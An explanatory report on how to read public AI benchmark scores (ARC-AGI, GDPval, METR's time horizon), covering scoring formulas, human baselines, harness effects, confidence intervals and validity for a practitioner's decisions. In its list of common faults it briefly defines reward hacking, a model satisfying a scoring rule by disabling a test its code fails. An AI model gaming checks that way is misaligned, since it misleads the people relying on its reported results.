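# What Public AI Benchmarks Tell a Practitioner: ARC-AGI, GDPval and METR's Time Horizon

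## What a benchmark score is and what a product decision needs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, and these scores are often the first evidence a practitioner sees. In this report, a practitioner is anyone who must decide whether and how to use an AI model in a product or workflow. Three of the most cited benchmarks are ARC-AGI, GDPval and METR's time horizon.

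Suppose a company wants an AI model to draft its customer contracts and finds three impressive benchmark results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the latest version of ARC-AGI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, an older model, scored 84.9% on GDPval, against 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Drawing on METR's measurements, the newsletter Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. These three results are for different models, and each measures something different.

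ARC-AGI, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently a system learns puzzles and games it has not seen before. The current version, described in the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of turn-based games that come without instructions and avoid language and outside knowledge.

OpenAI's GDPval covers work products from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists lawyers among those occupations. GDPval's headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's work to be as good as or better than a professional's.

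METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. It measures the time horizon of AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means how long the task takes a person.

None of these scores measures work on contracts. The team may also have come across praise from Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Live Science, in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, quoted Grupen as saying that GPT-6 Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". This praise does concern legal work, but it is a testimonial in a product launch and, unlike the benchmark scores, has no list of tasks or scoring rule for anyone to check.

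### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark's choice of tasks limits every later step, including how the work is scored. METR uses over a hundred software tasks with success criteria that a program can check. GDPval's 1,320 tasks require documents, slides and spreadsheets, whose quality is partly a matter of taste.

The scoring rule turns each attempt into a number. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work products, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Automatic scoring takes far less time, but it encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can readily score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives this warning in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators of AI models.

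A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and it sets the scale for a score. Under the rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an AI that needs 20 actions on a level where the baseline player needed 10 earns 25% for that level. The choice of baseline player therefore matters a good deal. ARC Prize first used the second-best person on each level, but switched to a more typical player because luck affected the earlier baseline, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. GDPval compares AI with the professional who wrote the task, while METR uses a contractor with relevant skills and little background on the project.

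Held-out tasks are tasks that a benchmark's makers keep private so that nobody can train a model on them. ARC Prize measured the 99.9% on a partly shared set that it calls "semi-private". OpenAI has published 220 of the GDPval tasks and kept the rest private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone further with a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

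A model also needs a harness to take a test. This is the software that passes it inputs, gives it tools, and controls what it remembers between steps. GPT-6 Astra scored its 99.9% in a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Its best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes down. Both scores are correct, but a headline may report only one of them.

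Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers or acts. Higher effort generally improves performance and costs more, so the International Network asks evaluators to publish the setting next to the score.

The number of attempts matters because models do not give the same answer every time. METR runs each task six times. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples per task from each model and gave each sample to three graders. The meaning of the result also depends on how evaluators combine the repeated attempts. If a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, then over three attempts its average success rate is 80%, its chance of succeeding at least once is 99%, and its chance of succeeding every time is 51%. Success on every attempt is called consistency, and it is more useful to a customer who receives a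 single contract than the chance of succeeding at least once.

A confidence interval is the range of values that remain plausible after allowing for chance. In the simplest method, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model scores 85% on a test of 220 tasks, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 220), or about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 80% to 90%. A gap of four or five points between two models on such a test could be real or could result from which tasks the test happened to include.

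NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Practitioners nearly always care about generalized accuracy, but its uncertainty interval is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

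Three common faults have names that recur in any discussion of scores:

- Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data.
- Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.
- Reward hacking is satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task as intended, for example by disabling a test that the model's code fails.

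### From a score to a decision

When METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they began from the complaint that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". One way to make it clearer is to write out what a practitioner has to believe in order to act on a score:

1. The score is correct for these tasks.
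2. The tasks represent the ability that the benchmark's makers name.
3. That ability carries over to the practitioner's own tasks.
4. The practitioner's set-up performs like the tested one.
5. The result is dependable enough and cheap enough to use.

Each premise can fail while those above it hold. A buyer who gives each of the five an 80% chance of holding, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% confident that all five hold. This figure is a rough guide, because real premises can be partly true and tend to be related, but the calculation shows how a respectable score can lead to a poor purchase even if no one made a gross mistake.

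A score can be wrong even for the benchmark's own tasks because of chance, faulty answer keys or reward hacking. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, contain errors. METR has people review suspicious runs for reward hacking before it publishes. Of the contract team's numbers, the 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is the weakest in this respect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the model is at the edge of what METR can measure.

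Whether the tasks represent the named ability is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. One component is content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of that phenomenon. Researchers often don't check construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, for example by treating a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically.

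GDPval covers office work much better than most tests, but only a small share of its tasks are legal, which matters to the contract team. The published set has five tasks for each of the 44 occupations, so a model could lose to the human lawyer on all five legal tasks and its overall win-or-tie rate would fall by only a little over two percentage points. An 84.9% average across dozens of occupations is therefore decent evidence about professional documents in general but weak evidence about legal ones.

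The ability must then carry over to the practitioner's own work, which evaluators call external validity. All three benchmark developers are fairly blunt about the limits. ARC Prize writes that its games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do, since experienced staff have knowledge of the project that the test leaves out. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A GDPval task is fully specified and comes with its files, and the model gets one try. OpenAI gives the contrasting example of a practising lawyer, who might revise a brief after the client's comments, or talk to the client and conclude that a brief was the wrong thing to write.

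Contract drafting has plenty of this. Someone has to know which clauses this customer fought over last year and what the sales staff have already promised. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of GPT-6 Astra's successor, includes a benchmark closer to the job, Harvey LAB-AA. It requires a model to find the relevant facts across source documents and produce a legal document that meets every requirement of a detailed brief. For this team, its score is probably more useful than the other three combined. But the benchmark supplies the brief, which somebody at the company would have to write.

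The team's set-up may also differ from the one in the test. Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code, and they ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to get its file-creation features. A company that calls the same models through an API without those tools, perhaps with web access switched off for confidentiality, is using a different system from the one tested. The International Network also cautions that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because some store its weights at lower precision to save money.

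Finally, a product decision needs evidence about dependability and cost. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the agent to fail half the time, and few companies would accept that failure rate in the contracts they send out. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. OpenAI reported in 2025 that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but added that the figures cover only the model's running time and fees. They leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the model into a workplace. For contracts, a lawyer's checking time could easily be the largest cost.

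How much of this a team must establish depends on the decision it is making. Public scores help most when a team is choosing between models, because only the order of the candidates matters. An overly tidy test affects every model, so the ranking may still be right even if the percentages are not. But a harness that suits one developer's models can reverse the order. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says such evaluations can inform procurement, particularly for organisations short of time or expertise, but cannot meet every objective.

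Whether to automate the work is harder to decide, because it depends on how well the model actually performs. The best of several models may still be too poor to draft a contract unsupervised, and a score can show that it is good enough only if all five premises hold.

The amount of human review a product needs depends on how often the model errs, how much harm each error does, and whether a reviewer would notice it. A headline average doesn't show any of these. A GDPval grader may prefer the professional's document because the model's is badly formatted or because it contains a wrong figure, and either counts as one loss. In a customer contract, bad formatting is embarrassing, but a liability cap with a missing zero is more serious, and a hurried reviewer could miss it if the rest of the draft reads well.

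## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

ARC-AGI is based on a definition of intelligence from AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at almost any single task with enough training data or hand-written rules. For example, a program can play Go better than any human and be useless at everything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it got. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes this more simply as how quickly one can learn new skills. Suppose two people do equally well on a Spanish exam, one after studying for six weeks and the other after growing up in Madrid. Only the first has shown a talent for learning languages.

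Chollet later founded ARC Prize with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The foundation similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

ARC-AGI tests learning, so its puzzles should not favour test-takers who already know more. A model that has read much of the internet would have a head start on any puzzle involving words or flags. Its designers therefore use only "core knowledge", a psychologists' term for a few concepts that people have without schooling. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* lists them: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers may not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". So a score does not measure whether a model knows law, medicine or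 accounting.

### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

An invented puzzle of this kind has three solved examples and a new grid to complete. In the first example, the outline of a blue rectangle sits on a black background with a single red cell outside it, and in the answer grid red fills the rectangle. In the second, the loose cell and the fill are both yellow. The third has two outlines, one with a gap in its side, and the colour fills only the unbroken one. The new grid has a green cell and three outlines, two of them with gaps. Most people would see fairly quickly that the unbroken rectangle should be filled with green. They need only the ideas of a closed shape and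 its inside, and they can't recall the answer from elsewhere because each puzzle has its own rule.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as a test of fluid intelligence, which means reasoning through new problems rather than drawing on stored knowledge. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. A designer might add a row of small symbols that pairs each shape with a colour, so the solver has to recognise the row as a key before applying the rule. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds on average, and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes about 300.

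AI systems made slow progress for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest score reached 53.5%, with a technique that briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's examples before the model answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 followed. They were early models that reason at length before answering, and o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1 made the benchmark famous.

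ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and reopened the gap between models and people. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, compared with 60% for the average person, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, ARC Prize reported. Both tests are now close to saturation. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. At least nine other entries also have 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize suspects that part of the rise comes from similar puzzles in the models' training data.

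### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, requires an agent to find evidence for itself, whereas a grid puzzle provides all of it from the start. The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a competition. On each turn, the agent receives a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which stays still while the agent chooses one action. Depending on the game, the agent can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

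The agent learns which actions are available. ARC Prize's instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but do not explain what counts as winning.

In cd82, a public ARC Prize game, the screen shows a container and a small image in the top left corner. An agent that tries the actions one by one will find that one rotates the container and another pours paint. It must then work out that the image is a target to reproduce and that the container's orientation determines which side the paint reaches. To win, it must align the container before each pour. The game has six increasingly difficult levels, and eight of the eleven people who tried it finished all of them.

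According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which covers ARC Prize's study of 160 game runs, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotates the container and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. The most common failure in the study was noticing what each action did without forming a theory of the game. Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 interpreted a game about key combinations as the arcade game *Breakout* and wasted its moves on that theory.

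The software used to run a model also affects its results here. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that the company's later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of cd82 in a harness that retained the model's reasoning.

### The scoring formula

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions an agent takes. Only moves that affect the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without losing points. For a level that the agent completes, let *a* be its number of actions and *h* the number in the human baseline. The technical report gives the level score as:

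S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes as many actions as the human scores 100% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The maximum is 115% according to both the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation, so the example below uses that figure. The formula as printed in the report would instead allow 1.15², or about 132%, for a level finished in very few actions.

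A game's score, E, is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the agent completes the first *k* of *n* levels, then:

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

The left-hand term is a cap that prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by completing the easy ones quickly. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of E over all games.

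Consider a game with five levels, the number in the report's own examples (real games have at least six):

| Level and weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (the ceiling) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56.25% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 5.84. Dividing that by the total weight of 15 gives the agent a score of 38.9%, even though it finished four of the five levels. The score is below the cap of 10/15, or 66.7%, so the cap doesn't change it.

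ARC Prize gives later levels more weight because an agent can sometimes pass an early level by luck. Squaring reduces the credit for blind trial and error, and the ceiling limits the effect of a freak shortcut. But a practitioner can't tell from the score alone how an agent performed. An agent would score 25% if it finished every game with twice as many actions as a human, or if it played a quarter of the games perfectly and got nowhere in the rest.

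Under the current rules, an AI can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize writes that such a score means it has matched or beaten the baseline on all of them. Extra credit on some levels can offset a shortfall on others. In a five-level game, an agent with 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to reach 100% overall.

### What "humans score 100%" means

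ARC Prize recruited its human testers from the general public, without selecting for any special ability, and tested them in person in San Francisco. It did not tell them that the study concerned AI. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Participants got one attempt at each game. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

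About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts "Humans score 100%" next to 0.26% for frontier AI. The human figure means that some of the people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person would solve every game or that any one person did.

Typical people do much worse. ARC Prize's published counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved one game, while only two of fourteen solved another. The private games are harder. So the blogger Alberto was wrong to write, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score above 90%. Earlier versions had a similar gap between what at least one person can solve and what a typical person solves. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study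 of 1,729 online workers who averaged 64% on a public set of the original puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

The baseline in the formula also leaves out failures. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the middle one (third place if four or five people finished). A forum user, momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the analysis to get the result they wanted. This is a fair complaint about the slogan, which compares a solvability check for humans with an efficiency score for AI. But a model that does well has matched the typical successful player, and many testers failed, so its score understates how well it did compared with all testers.

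### Scores from March to December 2026

Scores in ARC Prize's standard harness rose from almost nothing to about 80% in eight months.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

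The March figure, from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, uses the original, stricter human baseline. When ARC Prize relaxed the baseline in April, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, with 0.50%. Differences that small don't show which model is better. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window left time to run that model only at high reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at its own high setting, so the table somewhat exaggerates the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

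*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's year-end results, gives the latest standard-harness scores, including 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The semi-private set has only 55 games, so a score of 70% could have a standard error of up to six points. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore suggestive, but a buyer would need the game-by-game results to be confident in it.

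Models with similar scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can have very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. The figures come from ARC Prize's results table, which appears to list each model's best score in any harness, so part of the gap may come from the harness.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and in the harness that preserves its hidden reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI even after models learned to finish the games. It describes a nearly binary pattern in frontier models, in which a model plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands the game. Astra kept terse notes, in a kind of improvised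 algebra, on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves came next.

The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 37 times as much. More reasoning effort made the runs cheaper. At low effort Astra scored 17.5% and cost $38,166, presumably because an agent that hasn't worked out the game makes more moves, and every move costs money.

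### From a high score to general intelligence

ARC-AGI's makers define AGI as human-level efficiency in learning, and Astra has passed the human baseline on their measure of efficiency. Readers may reasonably ask why that doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI.

Concluding that Astra is generally intelligent requires accepting that counting actions captures efficiency. The count measures how much experience of a game the agent needed, which is close to what Chollet had in mind, but it leaves out computation and money. Astra needed about half as many moves as the baseline player, but its bill was many times larger. Whether it learned efficiently depends on which resource is scarce. Actions matter most for a robot that may break something with every wrong move, but they may hardly matter to a company that pays by the token (the small chunk of text by which developers bill for model use).

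Treating the scores as evidence of learning also assumes that the games were new to the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, has argued for years that these systems do well on problems close to their training data and much worse on problems further from it. The private games are secret, but their format has been public since a preview in 2025, and developers could train on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls this a plausible factor in Opus 5's jump, without evidence that Anthropic trained on the actual tasks. It cites Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, where Opus 5 statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. If Opus 5 had become much better at learning games in general, it should have pulled ahead there too. This is only one comparison, though,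 and it doesn't include Astra or any later model. ARC Prize also deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough.

A system can also do well on ARC-AGI without being generally capable. Faisal reports that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar score a year earlier on a different set of the puzzles, but the two models are clearly not equal in general ability. The Austrian press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 without internet access in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize keeps purpose-built systems like these off its official leaderboard because it regards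 a score as evidence of generality only when the system was not prepared for the test. Outsiders cannot fully check whether commercial models meet that condition.

Finally, the games would have to represent the full range of skills that people can learn, and they don't. Their rules are fixed, each has a definite way to win, and the core-knowledge restriction rules out anything involving language. Learning to negotiate or to run a small business involves language and has no fixed rules or definite way to win. This is the weakest part of the argument, and ARC Prize agrees. It calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that the model is AGI, and notes that it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

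The foundation's position is consistent with its earlier one, though a critic could accuse it of moving the goalposts. When it released the human data in the spring, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, a system that fails at simple games isn't AGI, but one that masters them might still fail at something else, so a test of this kind can rule out AGI but cannot confirm it.

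The better evidence for generality comes from mathematics. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's team sees the same abilities (finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring) in the proofs that AI produced in 2026, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. These are real achievements in a very different field, but mathematics, like the games, has fixed rules and a definite test of success. The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will include tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

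### What a practitioner may infer

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is decent evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar system by trying things out, if the system has stable rules and gives clear feedback. Suppose a company wants an agent to learn to use an old, undocumented stock-control program. This task resembles an ARC-AGI-3 game, so a model that scores 80% is a better candidate than one that scores 3%. The company should let the agent explore a test copy first, because a careless move in a live system could delete customer records, while in the games it loses a few points at most.

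An ARC-AGI score, high or low, does not measure professional knowledge or writing ability, because the designers removed both from the test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and 84.9% on GDPval, so a buyer who rejected it for office documents because of its ARC-AGI-3 score would have made a mistake.

The score also doesn't show whether a model is dependable, because it averages over many games and doesn't measure whether the model would solve the same game again. ARC Prize's observation that models either understand a game or flounder is more useful for judging dependability. During its official tests, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, partly to save money. A company could set a similar limit on an agent learning new software and have a person take over when the agent reaches it.

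## How the software around a model changes its score

The company with the old stock-control program couldn't operate it with a model alone. The model would need a harness to press the keys and to include the earlier steps in each request, because a model keeps no record between requests. The product that the staff used would also include a screen, a login, permissions and probably a person to call when the agent got stuck.

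A score can therefore describe a model, a model in a particular harness, or a finished product. Nobody can measure a model entirely by itself, because even the simplest test needs software to pass in the questions, so "a model's score" means its score in a harness that adds very little. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter, because ARC Prize runs the same models on the same private games in two harnesses.

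### What happens between two actions

ARC Prize's Standard harness repeats these steps on every turn:

1. It receives the latest picture from the game as text and adds it to the history.
2. It sends the history to the model with a short set of instructions.
3. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply containing one action and any notes.
4. The harness passes the action to the game. If the model gives its action in an invalid structured format, the harness asks again, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*.
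5. It adds the visible reply to the history and discards the private reasoning.
6. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, it drops the oldest turns.

A model playing cd82, the game with the paint container, might work out in its private reasoning that the container's orientation determines where the paint lands, then reply only with the action that rotates it. On the next turn, the history shows the rotation but not the reason for it, so the model has to work out the rule again. Writing the rule in a note would prevent this, but only until the harness drops the turn containing the note. That can happen quite soon, because each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 pictures.

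The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each model's developer offers. For OpenAI's models, it sends their private reasoning back with each new request, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the history gets long, it replaces old turns with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI tested these two features in July 2026 because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 despite having solved an old open problem in mathematics. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3% with both features on, while its output tokens fell to about a sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but neither comparison is sound because both of those scores come from the semi-private games.

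By September, ARC Prize was running both harnesses itself. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
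| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher and cost less in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness at every level of reasoning effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the public and semi-private games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

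In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

### Which part of the harness makes the difference

The two harnesses differ in several ways. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, varied these differences roughly one at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He changed the treatment of old turns and private reasoning, as well as a sentence in the Standard instructions that invites the model to write down any information to carry forward.

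| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed most of the gap, even though the harness still discarded the private reasoning. Exactly how much of the gap it closed is uncertain, because Lencevicius counted one run per game in each set-up and chose games where the published gap was already large. Two runs of the Standard set-up on one game scored 58 and 18. But counting the 58 instead of the 18 would have raised the Standard mean only to about 19, so the benefit of summarising looks real on these games.

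Astra's results support the same conclusion. The Provider Adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with effort set to none, when there should be little or no private reasoning to send back. Most of that increase presumably came from how the harness handled the history.

A second experiment by Lencevicius shows when lost history is harmful. He gave OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna simulated tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier step. When the harness had dropped the fact but Luna could look it up again, it succeeded in all 200 episodes. When Luna couldn't look it up, it succeeded in 15, about what guessing would achieve. With the full history, it succeeded every time in both cases.

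No screen displays the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, so they are like the facts that Luna couldn't look up. An agent in the stock-control program would encounter both facts it can look up and facts it can't. It can always check the number of boxes in the warehouse, but if it has worked out that the program silently rejects orders entered after five o'clock, that knowledge may exist only in its history.

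Dropping old turns can also cost more than keeping them. In the same experiment, it reduced Luna's token use by 10% to 16%, but the bill was about three to four times as high. Developers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed it, and removing the oldest turns changes the beginning. This may partly explain why Astra's Standard runs cost more.

### Why 99.9% against 7.8% is the wrong comparison

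After Astra's launch, many reports, including one from TNW, compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges this and explains that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Because both the model and the harness differed, the 92-point gap doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

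Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, about 55 points above Sol's 7.8%. With the memory features on, the nearest available figures are 99.9% for Astra and 38.3% for Sol, though these come from different sets of games. Astra is much better in both comparisons. TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, since Sol had much the same features and still scored far below 99.9%.

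The ARC Prize results page lists GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column, which makes it easy to repeat the mistake. The page appears to mix scores from the two harnesses, which can also change the ranking. In the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. On the results page, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 97.72% and Argon with 97.46%. That spread of less than three points is worth less than two of the 55 games, so a buyer who saw only the results page would reasonably conclude that the three models are about equal.

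### A common harness or a production one

ARC Prize prefers a common harness partly because it treats all developers' models alike, and partly because an engineer can build a good deal of human intelligence into a harness. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, so its score doesn't measure a model's ability.

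A minimal harness also exposes weaknesses that a better one might hide. A model that is bad at choosing what to write down, for example, will do badly in the Standard harness. This is useful to know if a company's own software is equally plain.

OpenAI replies that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. A test without them measures a set-up that most OpenAI users never encounter. This argument is strong for a company that will use those products or switch on the same features in the API, but weaker for one whose own software discards the reasoning and drops old messages.

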